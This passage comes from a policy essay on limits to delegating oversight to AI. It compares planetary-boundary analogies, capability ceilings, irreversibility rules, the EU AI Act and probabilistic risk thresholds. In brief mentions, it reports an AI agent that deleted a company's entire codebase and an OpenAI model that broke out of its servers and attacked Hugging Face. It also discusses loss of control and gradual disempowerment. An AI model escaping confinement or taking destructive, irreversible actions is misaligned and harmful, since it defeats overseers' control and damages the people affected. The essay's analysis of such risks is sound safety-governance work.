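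He contrasted this with climate, where "the physics does not negotiate", and gave 1.5 and 2 degrees as examples of clear physical thresholds. That overstates the contrast. Governments negotiated those two figures, and the damage from warming increases below, between and above them. People can also shift danger points in nature, for example by clearing part of a rainforest. The better distinction is how much control people have. A parliament can fund a new inspectorate within a year or two, but it cannot make an ice sheet more tolerant of heat.

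If the limit can move, a government that has crossed it can return to safety by reducing the use of AI or by strengthening its institutions. But a company that wants to go further can also argue that its new safeguards have moved the boundary, and somebody has to be able to check that claim. Thomä and Caldecott leave open whether AI can expand its own boundaries or will erode the conditions for using it safely.

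Unlike the planetary version, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's safe operating space has a lower limit. Using too little AI has downsides, which the group describes as forgone benefits and "stranded capital built for greater use". Forgone benefits are a good reason for a lower limit. If software finds tumours that doctors miss, a hospital that refuses it to keep every decision in human hands harms its patients.

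Stranded capital is a weaker reason for setting a lower edge. If companies build twice as many data centres as anyone needs, more capital will lie idle at any given level of use. The companies' mistake would then raise the lower edge, and a level of use that had been adequate would count as too little. Investors need to know about that loss, but it doesn't affect how much oversight a society should keep.

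The focus on investors also shapes the four scenarios, which differ in whether AI investments keep their value and whether society stays within its boundaries. Investors and society both do well in "Goldilocks" and lose in "Icarus". In "Luddite", society avoids harm but the industry suffers, because new rules, angry consumers and weak profits keep companies from deploying much AI. In "Gilded Cage", companies deploy AI without constraint and it harms many people. Technology contains the political and economic fallout, but the economy splits into winners and losers.

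Of the four scenarios, Gilded Cage is the closest to gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence without a crash. AI investments also hold their value, so share prices would not reveal the problem, and an investor who cared only about returns would have little reason to prevent it.

### Ceilings on capability

A limit could instead apply to the AI systems themselves. The SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed one in August 2026 called the SAFE AI Operating Point. Toh and Jain (2026) describe it in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* as an upper bound on capability and autonomy beyond which people cannot retain effective control. Five dimensions determine the bound: capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Toh and Jain, who belong to the foundation, add that access to systems below the bound should narrow as those systems become more capable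 and more autonomous.

This ceiling protects only human control, so large benefits cannot justify raising it. In that respect it is more like a planetary boundary than the cost-benefit version of Silicon Boundaries is. But it marks the point where control fails, so developers would have to stay some distance below it, and Toh and Jain do not say how far.

The proposal writes the limit as C ≤ C_max, where C is a system's capability and C_max is the highest capability that anyone should build or deploy. It gives no value for C_max and labels the curves in its main diagram "illustrative, not measured". The formula also leaves out autonomy, although the verbal definition includes it. Autonomy does affect who can use a system, on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. A more autonomous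 system would therefore have fewer users, but there is no ceiling on autonomy itself. This is a serious omission for oversight, since a less capable system that acts alone for weeks may be harder to correct than a more capable one that only answers questions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats generality, the range of things a system can do, as a further dimension. Its example is a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be highly intelligent and autonomous but would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. A ceiling set without considering generality might needlessly forbid such a car.

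In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recommended perplexity as a variable for capability that developers can measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before, with lower values indicating better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and for the newest models that number has fallen to about 2.2.

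Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A week later, according to A News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That limit would explicitly link capability to checking, which the formula C ≤ C_max does not do. But it concerns developers monitoring their own models. A developer could monitor a model very well while the ministries and banks that use it stopped checking its work.

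PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity but did not set a first limit or a date. He also wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so past readings are a weak guide to where danger begins.

Perplexity is an incomplete measure even of capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself listed this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing developers who use different test data.

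*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) rejects this approach. It argues that, for many routes to catastrophe, what a system controls and knows matters more than how intelligent it is. It recommends that developers keep models in an advisory role by default and require explicit approval before a model acts by itself. Mission-critical actions would need approval through dedicated hardware. The paper makes an exception for purely digital work, where a system does not have to wait for slow physical experiments and intelligence alone may count for more.

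### Limits on irreversible actions

Shu and Wei also put the limit on what AI systems may do, and they support it with a mathematical model. They calculate a system's "control mass" by multiplying four quantities: how often the system makes decisions, how much each decision matters, how many processes it affects, and the share of the system's decisions that take effect and that no one outside can reverse in substance. The person, institution or AI system with the largest control mass is, in effect, in charge.

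In an invented example, an insurance office's AI system makes 1,000 claims decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 and affecting one process. While the system only advises, its control mass is zero. When the office lets it make the final decision on half of the claims, its control mass becomes 500. A manager who makes ten final decisions a day, each with an impact of 20, has a control mass of 200, so the system is now in charge. But if each of the manager's decisions should be given an impact of 100, the manager has a control mass of 1,000 and is still in charge. Who is in charge therefore depends on a scale for impact that nobody has agreed on. Shu and Wei accept that control mass is not a physical quantity and that others would have to calibrate the model with simulations or case studies.

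Their three boundaries do not depend on that calibration:

- AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, such as the use of force or the shutdown of critical infrastructure.
- AI systems have no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls and large computing clusters.
- The authority of AI systems to expand their own powers grows no faster than a fixed rate, written ε, unless someone outside approves.

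The argument for these limits rests on how many actions an AI system takes. Suppose that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss each time it acts. If it acts 100,000 times a day and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 10% in a day and 63% in ten days. A low error rate is therefore not enough protection when an institution delegates a great many actions, and it is safer to withhold the power to do irreversible damage. Independence is a strong assumption, since copies of the same model tend to share faults. In practice, long periods without failures might be followed by many failures at once.

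Irreversible damage of this kind has already happened on a small scale. The Singapore Consensus cites an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A rule requiring human approval for any deletion by the agent would have addressed that case without anyone first having to estimate the probability of a deletion.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that a human institution will keep the largest control mass as long as all three boundaries hold. The proof has a gap because the limit on self-expansion, ε, applies only to the rate of growth, so a system's authority can still grow without bound. If ε allows authority to grow by 1% of its original level each year, it could double in a century and keep growing. The theorem would need a cap on the total, or a rate of zero. Shu and Wei give no value for ε, and they define irreversible decisions as those with a "large" expected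 cost of reversal without saying how large.

A rule about irreversible decisions would also miss the slow pressures that a boundary is meant to catch. A bank can reverse any single loan decision, so the rule would let it delegate them all. After ten years it may have nobody left who can judge a loan, which would make the delegation as a whole irreversible. Shu and Wei describe this process when they discuss how organisations adapt to AI, but their rule applies to each decision separately and would not stop it.

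### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it limits | Who would measure it | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Boundaries (Thomä and Caldecott) | Effects of AI and related technologies on society | The research programme, with indicators and expert scores | None yet |
| SAFE AI Operating Point (as Toh and Jain describe it) | Capability and autonomy of AI systems | Independent bodies for access; unspecified for the ceiling | None |
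| Common limits (OpenAI) | Capability of new models until monitoring improves | Developers, with a shared measure | Readings of perplexity, but no limit |
| Irreversibility boundaries (Shu and Wei) | Powers that AI systems hold | Outside reviewers, unspecified | Zero for two of the three; no value for ε |

None of these proposals contains a measured threshold for oversight. The zeros in Shu and Wei's model are rules derived from a principle, like the zero limit on untested chemicals, rather than from evidence about where danger begins. The perplexity figures are measurements of something other than oversight.

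The proposals also differ in how hard their limits would be to measure. A regulator can inspect an AI system's access rights to see whether it has permission to shut down a power station. Finding out whether a country's officials still exercise meaningful agency would take surveys, tests and lengthy debate about definitions. Perplexity is simple for developers to measure, but they have a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot easily check it while each company uses its own test data. Toh and Jain prefer that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide which tier of access a system belongs in, and the same reasoning would apply to a ceiling.

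Governments could adopt rules on irreversible actions now, since such rules need no estimate of a threshold. The case for also looking for a boundary is that these rules would still let societies delegate millions of reversible decisions to AI, which together may become hard to undo. Silicon Boundaries is the only one of the four proposals that sets out to track cumulative effects across a whole society, but it is also the furthest from having a variable that anyone can measure.

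## The view that limits on delegation are chosen, not discovered

In many countries, juries decide whether defendants are guilty of serious crimes. If researchers built an AI system that made fewer mistakes than juries, some people would want to use it, and others would insist that only fellow citizens should be able to send a person to prison. Better measurements of the error rate would not settle the disagreement, because the two groups want different things from a trial.

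People who see limits on delegation as political choices think that, for most limits, scientists can estimate the downsides and what might go wrong without them, but people still have to choose where to set them. Critics of planetary boundaries have made a similar argument about environmental limits for more than a decade, and the scientists who work on the boundaries have answered it.

### Limits that societies set for themselves

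In *From planetary to societal boundaries* (2021), Brand, Muraca and colleagues, most of them social scientists, propose that societies collectively define their own thresholds, called *societal boundaries*, and commit to not crossing them. A city might cap its commercial floor space to protect public land, or a country might leave its oil in the ground, even though no measurement requires them to.

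The argument rests on an idea of freedom as autonomy, which literally means giving oneself one's own laws. A community that limits itself is therefore exercising its freedom, while one that follows an outside rule, such as the demands of the market, is not. Brand and colleagues do not discuss AI, but the distinction is easy to apply to it. A hospital that hands its diagnoses to software because every competitor has done so is following the market's rule. It would be closer to following its own if its patients and staff had debated the change.

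Brand and colleagues object that scientists who present limits as facts of nature take decisions out of politics. Calling a limit "safe" can also obscure who is safe. A global limit of 1.5°C of warming might protect living conditions in some regions while putting severe pressure on people who live on low coasts or depend on Andean glaciers. Oversight raises the same question, because a benefits office in which people check every decision is not safe for claimants whom those people treat with contempt.

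Even so, the group accepts in a note that tipping points themselves are not social constructs. A parliament can vote to keep its coral reefs, but they will still die if the sea gets too warm. It can also declare that officials may take tax assessment back from AI at any time, but they won't be able to once nobody remembers how to assess a tax return. A society that wants to choose its limits therefore needs to answer the factual question of roughly when a choice will become impossible to carry out.

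Another difficulty is that a society's ability to choose a limit may depend on what the limit is meant to protect, which is citizens' influence over the state. Brand and colleagues admit there is no guarantee that a society would vote to limit itself. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, the chance might shrink with time, because citizens would be losing the influence they need to make the state restrict delegation. This is a reason to choose limits early, even with poor evidence.

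### Who draws the line

In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, Biermann and Kim (2020) show how a change of wording can move power from policy-makers to experts. Their example is a government limit on how much of a pollutant factories may discharge into a river. If the government treats the limit as a policy target, elected politicians weigh clean water against jobs and other needs, but if it treats the limit as a natural boundary, experts identify the number and politicians only enforce it.

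The experts were also an unrepresentative group. According to Biermann and Kim, the 2009 proposal's 29 authors were almost all natural scientists, and none was a scholar from the Global South. The group did not systematically seek the views of governments or citizens, although its limits might have profound consequences for both. Biermann and Kim warn of a world in which the operating space of humankind is "decided by professors, not by the people". The Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab* makes a similar charge.

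The boundary scientists reply that they state the risk and leave the response to politics. Their 2015 update said that the framework does not dictate how societies should develop. *Democratising planetary boundaries* (Pickering and Persson, 2019) proposes a procedure for dividing the work this way. Experts would propose boundaries as warnings and be open about the value judgements in them. Governments and citizens would then negotiate "planetary targets", which could differ from the boundaries, and both sides would revise their figures as they learned from each other. Åsa Persson co-wrote the 2009 proposal, so this defence comes partly from inside the group.

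The reply works well for thresholds, since a scientist who reports the temperature at which an ice sheet melts is not governing anyone. It works less well for boundaries. Pickering and Persson quote a 2011 article in which Steffen, Rockström and a colleague called the position of a boundary "a normative judgment". Yet Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024), in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, write that scientists set boundaries "purely on biophysical grounds". The two statements are consistent only if "grounds" means the evidence and excludes the decision about how much risk to accept.

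Some of the scientists have also gone beyond stating risks. The 2011 article called for an institution with authority above individual countries, a "global referee" that would manage the trade-offs between them. Noel Castree, in a comment for the Great Transition Initiative, pointed out that Rockström's case for a more equal world does not follow from his research on boundaries. Castree, who was not hostile to the case itself, argued that scientists should explain what their findings imply for people with different values, rather than tie them to one set of values.

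The scientists could make their reply more convincing by publishing several possible limits, for more and less cautious societies. Researchers who study oversight could do the same. They might report, for example, how quickly assessors lose their skill when they handle 50%, 20% or 5% of cases themselves, and let a parliament decide how much loss to accept.

The critics are right about who drew the boundaries, but in practice the professors have had little power. Several drafts of United Nations decisions on sustainable development mentioned planetary boundaries, but governments left them out of the final document of the 2012 Rio conference and the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015. Biermann and Kim explain that governments, especially those of poorer countries, would not rank planetary limits above goals such as ending hunger.

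AI experts may have more power and less independence than climate scientists, because much of the knowledge about AI belongs to companies with a commercial interest in where the limits are set. Climate scientists gain nothing comparable from a particular carbon dioxide reading.

### The criticism in "Frontier Panic"

Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, extends the charge of expert power to AI in *Frontier Panic* (2026), an essay for Palladium magazine. She argues that people who talk about AI safety have borrowed a pattern from talk about the climate. They place a catastrophe beyond an imagined threshold, assign specialists to watch it, and call on everyone to slow down before reaching it. In her view, the specialists gain moral authority by judging how close others may come to the danger.

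Wakefield gives the term "frontier model" as an example. It once meant one of the most advanced AI systems, but around 2023 developers and governments began to use it for systems whose possible dangers call for special oversight. She traces this thinking partly to a 2010 talk in which Rockström compared humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls and said there was a fence upstream. She answers that people travel from around the world to stand at that edge. She thinks new abilities and forms of art appear at thresholds, and that early guardrails could prevent them. She fears that AI will become a closed service run by a few companies, with surveillance and censorship justified in the name of safety.

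The resemblance between two kinds of warning is weak evidence about whether either danger is real. A forecaster who warns of a hurricane also gains authority, even though the hurricane may be real. Wakefield accepts that some of the risks are real, and her essay opens with an actual incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The waterfall is a poor comparison for delegation because visitors to Victoria Falls mostly risk their own lives and can step back, whereas a person whose benefit claim goes to an unchecked system did not choose the risk.

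Wakefield's question about who sets the limits is harder to dismiss. Ceilings on AI capability tend to give power to the few organisations that can test advanced systems. A limit on delegation could do the opposite, since it would leave more decisions with doctors, jurors and local officials. This follows from her worry about concentrated authority, though she does not draw the conclusion herself because she distrusts guardrails in general.

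### Sharing out a global limit

Even when countries agree on a global limit, they have to decide how much of it each may use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world can emit another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. An equal split among eight billion people would give each person 50 tonnes, so a country of 80 million people would get 4 billion tonnes. If shares followed current emissions and the country produced 2% of the world's total, it would get 8 billion. If shares accounted for each country's emissions since 1850, it might get nothing. All three results are consistent with the same climate science.

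Researchers have tried several ways of dividing planetary boundaries. Biermann and Kim cite a study of the European Union which concluded that dividing them was "neither feasible nor desirable". A study of Switzerland gave every person on Earth an equal share. It also had to account for trade, since about half of the environmental impact of Swiss residents' consumption occurs abroad. A government that counted only the damage at home could meet its limit by importing more.

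The choice of variable can also favour some countries. The 2009 land boundary capped cropland at 15% of the world's land. The 2015 version instead set a minimum of 75% of the original forest. Many European countries cut down their forests centuries ago, so much of the duty to preserve forest now falls on countries that still have it.

Dividing a limit on delegation would be at least as contentious. A country with one doctor for every 10,000 people has much more to gain from AI diagnosis than a country with one for every 250. If doctors had to make 70% of diagnoses in both countries, patients in the first might get no diagnosis. Companies could also avoid a national limit by moving decisions abroad. A bank, for example, could buy credit assessments from a foreign firm that uses no human reviewers.

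The problem is smaller for oversight than for carbon because a loss of oversight can stay within one country. Carbon dioxide from any country warms the whole planet, but if courts in Norway stop checking their software, courts in Kenya can still check theirs. Biermann and Kim doubt that a global rule makes sense for resources such as freshwater, whose scarcity is largely regional, and much of oversight seems similar. A shared limit would matter most where one country's failure can harm others, as with nuclear weapons or AI agents that spread across borders. It would also matter where competition between countries pushes each to delegate more than it wants.

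### Limits on delegation that already exist

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is probably the most detailed legal limit. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, judge whether someone can repay a loan, or decide on public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, avoid trusting it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

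In effect, the article forbids high-risk systems that people cannot oversee, but it does not require a person to review every decision. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law had moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

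The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed on a much narrower limit when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command system. It also leaves both free to use AI to detect missiles, interpret warnings and rank possible responses. A president with ten minutes to decide might therefore make the decision himself but rely on AI for nearly everything he knows about the attack.

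The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. The call itself forbids nothing, but its organisers suggest things an agreement might prohibit, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down.

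All three apply to particular uses or kinds of behaviour. None of them limits the total amount that a society delegates.

### How every rule can hold while oversight shrinks

A law can halve the exhaust that each new car may emit, but if the number of cars triples, total exhaust rises by half even though every driver obeys the law. Rules on single uses of AI have the same weakness.

A country might have 200 benefits offices, each with 30 people who can assess a claim. If every office bought an AI system that met Article 14 and kept only three trained people to oversee it, the number of people in the country who can assess a claim would fall from 6,000 to 600. An inspector would find a stop button and a competent overseer in every office. But if the offices had all bought the same system and it failed, 600 people would face the work that once occupied 6,000. Stopping the system would also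 stop the payments, and overseers who knew all this would be slow to press the button.

A society could also choose a limit on total delegation. It might decide that at least 2,000 people must remain able to assess claims without AI, or that people must handle one case in ten from start to finish. Brand and colleagues discuss a similar idea for consumption, in which citizens agree on a minimum that everyone needs and a maximum that leaves enough for others. Nobody had put these "consumption corridors" into practice when Brand and colleagues wrote.

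The figure of 2,000 would be a political choice, but officials would still have to count assessors and test their skills to know whether the country was meeting it. Choosing a limit on the total therefore avoids the search for a threshold, but the limit needs a control variable just as much as a discovered one does.

### Whether declared limits hold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge from its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

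Anthropic's pledge to pause would have mattered most when pausing alone put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The new policy makes an exception for that situation, which is understandable. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a developer can stop without having promised to, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it likes. Both cases suggest that a limit one company sets for itself is unreliable under competition.

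The postponement of Article 14 shows that legal limits can move too, although a legislature has to change them in public. People have crossed most of the planetary boundaries, which is not encouraging. That record would be more damning if any government had promised to respect the boundaries as a set, but they were only warnings, which governments mostly ignored.

Brand and colleagues attribute this failure to the structure of the economy. Firms have to expand to keep their position, and governments depend on tax revenue from growth, so the institutions that would enforce a limit lose money when it takes effect. Delegation creates the same conflict, even if one doesn't share the group's broader criticism of capitalism. A finance ministry that saves on wages when a benefits office automates is poorly placed to protect the number of human assessors.

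Limits sometimes hold when the people who want them can block a specific project. Brand and colleagues cite a survey of 649 cases of resistance to fossil-fuel and low-carbon energy projects. In more than a quarter, the developers cancelled, suspended or delayed the project. A delay is a modest success, and the survey does not show that resistance caused every one of these outcomes. Opponents can physically block a mine, but an office may hand a task to AI through a software update that nobody outside notices.

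### Why the limits on ozone-depleting substances held

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a declared limit can work. Biermann and Kim credit it with almost completely ending the production and use of substances that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it 22 years before anyone proposed a planetary boundary for ozone, and Biermann and Kim think the boundary added little.

The governments did not discover the right limit at the start, either. They first agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, with stronger evidence of the damage, they agreed to stop using them altogether. Negotiating a limit, measuring what happened and then negotiating a stricter one is close to the procedure that Pickering and Persson recommend, and it needed both science and politics.

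Ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to limit than carbon dioxide or delegation to AI. Governments largely agreed on the aim, because few people benefit from a thinner ozone layer. A small number of companies made the chemicals, so officials could count production at the factory. Manufacturers also found substitutes, and consumers rarely noticed the difference. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them pay for the change.

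The treaty also changed the effects of competition by barring its members from trading in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside. A country that refused to join could therefore lose customers and supplies, and each new member made staying out more costly.

Delegation to AI meets few of these conditions. People disagree about the aim, since many would welcome faster decisions with less human involvement. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but millions of offices decide how to use them, and nobody can count those decisions the way they could count a factory's output. Delegation also has no simple substitute, because much of the saving comes from not paying people to do the work. Better tools for human reviewers might preserve part of the saving, but firms would still need the reviewers. The nuclear statement comes closest to the ozone case because it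 has few parties, who share an aim and give up little, but it lacks any means of checking compliance.

The trade rule would be the easiest for governments to copy. The AI Act already applies to some companies outside the European Union if people inside it use their systems' output. A foreign firm that sells credit assessments to a European bank could therefore have to meet the same standard of oversight as a European firm. If enough large markets did this, a company that kept human reviewers would be at less of a disadvantage. But the rule would protect only the oversight the law requires for each system, so governments would still need a separate limit on the total oversight handed to AI.

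## The view that probabilities of harm should set the limit

A country that keeps 2,000 people able to assess benefit claims without AI has to pay them every year, and its finance ministry will eventually ask what harm they prevent. Supporters of event-based risk models would name a specific harm, such as a software failure that stops payments for more than a month, and estimate how likely it is with 2,000 assessors and with 600.

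The ministry can dispute an answer stated as a probability. If the yearly chance of a long stoppage is 4% with 600 assessors and 1% with 2,000 (both percentages are invented), the extra 1,400 people prevent about one stoppage every 33 years. A second software supplier might achieve the same for less money, or flood defences might prevent more harm for the same money. Planetary boundaries don't allow either comparison, because each has its own scale and none gives the chance of a particular harm.

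The approach also leaves people free to delegate wherever nobody can name a harm that outweighs the benefit.

### Risk thresholds in other industries and in AI

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looked at how other industries use such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

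That middle band looks like the zone of increasing risk beyond a planetary boundary, but it exists because safety costs money, whereas the planetary zone exists because scientists don't know where the danger begins.

Most regulators appear to have copied their probability limits from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. A society that sets its limits by probability therefore still has to make a political choice about how much risk to accept.

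In 2024, AI developers did not appear to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds, abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. An example would be the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. According to Koessler and colleagues, developers mostly considered whether such an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

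The European Union's AI Act uses an even more indirect measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, the Act will require developers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it does not quantify that level.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would improve on this. A developer that measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit before seeing the estimate also makes it harder for the developer to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. A regulator that sets only the tolerable risk leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards.

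The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and people use the same model for many purposes. Developers would also have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each step towards a harm, so that no single person controls the result. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them, and that developers should use risk thresholds mainly to choose better capability thresholds.

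They suggest that a threshold could cover only direct harms, which would exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. The same rule would probably exclude a slow loss of oversight. In most cases where AI worsens an existing risk, they prefer to measure how much each system adds to it. If a thousand hospitals each add a thousandth of the danger, every one could pass. They warn of a related problem among developers, who might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. A risk threshold for oversight would therefore have to apply to the total risk from all systems.

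### Writing the loss of human influence as an event

Gradual disempowerment has no obvious date, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines its end point as the event in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic way of regaining it. People might still be alive and prosperous afterwards. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough to meet the definition.

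They place this event beside two others, human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and write the probability of reaching at least one of the three as:

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E means that at least one of the three events happens, and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. The probability of C is p, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three events if C happens. The last term covers permanent losses that occur without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment.

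As an invented example, if p is 10% and Q is 80%, the first term is 2%. If the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3%, the total is 5%. An analyst who studied only catastrophes would report 2%, assuming, perhaps without noticing, that gradual disempowerment cannot happen.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities, but recommend measuring narrower ones, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, the chance that they then stop it, and the chance that a service recovers after a disruption. A benefits office could run such a test by planting faults in its software. If staff noticed 80% of the faults in time and corrected 90% of those, they would stop 72% of them. The test would show whether one of the defences against permanent disempowerment worked, but not how probable permanent disempowerment is.

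The definition still depends on the word "meaningful". Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they don't say how to measure it or how low is too low. Before anyone can estimate the probability of the event, somebody has to choose a variable and set a threshold for it, which is much of the work of setting a boundary.

### From a hazard to a limit on delegation

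Analysts could calculate a limit if they could measure the share of a society's oversight that AI has taken over and the chance of an irreversible loss at each level. The figures in this example are invented. The *hazard* is the chance that the loss happens in a given year, if it has not happened already.

| Share of oversight delegated | Yearly hazard | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | about 2% |
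| 60% | 1% | about 18% |
| 90% | 5% | about 64% |

To get the last column, the analysts calculate the chance of avoiding the loss in every year and subtract it from 100%. At 60% delegation, the society has a 99% chance of avoiding the loss each year, so its chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves a risk of about 18%.

Suppose the society will tolerate a 5% risk over 20 years. The yearly hazard h must satisfy (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.95, so h is about 0.26%. This lies between the hazards for 30% and 60% delegation, which differ by a factor of ten. If the hazard grows by the same factor with each extra percentage point of delegation, it reaches 0.26% at about 42%, so the society may delegate up to about 42% of its oversight.

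The society can also use the calculation to value a safeguard. If regular drills without AI halved the hazard at every level, the limit would rise to about 51%. The society could then compare the cost of the drills with the benefit of delegating another nine percentage points.

The choice of period matters too. A yearly hazard of 0.26% gives a 5% risk over 20 years but about 23% over a century, and a permanent loss would affect people for much longer than that.

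The weak point of this approach is its hazard estimates, because an error of a factor of ten is quite possible for an event that has never happened. If the true hazards are ten times higher than estimated, the limit falls to about 12%, assuming the same pattern continues below 30%, and if they are ten times lower, it rises to about 78%. A society that delegated 42%, believing the risk was 5%, would face a risk of about 40% if the hazards were ten times higher.

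The probabilities give a range, and where a society sets its limit within that range depends on how cautious it is. A cautious society would choose 12% and treat everything between 12% and 78% as increasingly risky. Earth-system scientists use the same reasoning to place their boundaries.

Someone who trusts probabilities more could average the risk across the three sets of hazards. If the analysts consider all three equally likely, the average risk over 20 years reaches 5% at about 26% delegation. This limit is looser than 12%, and it means accepting a risk of about 13% if the worst set of hazards is correct. Averaging makes good use of what the analysts know if they have a reason for the weights, but they may choose equal weights only because they have no such reason.

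### Probability inside a planetary boundary

Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, noted that planetary boundaries researchers recommend staying a safe distance from thresholds whose position they don't know, while researchers who study global catastrophes try to reduce the overall probability of one. They combined these ideas as *probabilistic thresholds*, which assign a probability to crossing the danger point.

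*Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2014) uses the carbon dioxide boundary as an example. Keeping to 350 parts per million makes it more likely that the ice sheets will survive, but does not guarantee it. Baum proposes that policy-makers first choose an acceptable probability of crossing the danger point and then calculate the boundary from it. As an invented example, suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 450 parts per million. A society that accepts a 5% chance of crossing it would set the boundary at 355, and one that accepts 20% would set it at 370. This method has the advantage of expressing the value judgement as an explicit number that people can debate.

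This kind of probability differs from a yearly hazard. If the danger point is at 380, a world that stays at 355 never reaches it, so the risk does not grow each year. A yearly hazard of 0.26% adds to the total risk every year. Oversight could fail in either way. A tax authority that needs at least 50 experienced assessors to train new ones has a danger point, while a faulty software update could cause a failure in any year. Analysts would have to decide which kind of failure they were modelling before they could calculate a limit.

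Baum and Handoh also proposed a boundary for human systems, beyond which humanity risks a catastrophe. They applied it to phosphorus, which washes off farmland into rivers and lakes and lowers the oxygen in the water. The worst case is a mass death of ocean life. Baum thinks this probably cannot happen for thousands of years, and that civilisation might survive without seafood. Crossing a boundary for nature could therefore be terrible for the oceans without being a catastrophe for people.

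A similar distinction helps with oversight, although Baum and Handoh apply their framework to the environment. A society could hardly suffer from losing the ability to check the software that recommends library books, but losing the ability to check the software that warns of a nuclear attack could be fatal. A limit on the total share of oversight handed to AI would count both losses without showing which matters more. An estimate of the harm would show the difference, which is probably the best reason to keep probabilities in any scheme of boundaries.

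### When delegation is worth the risk

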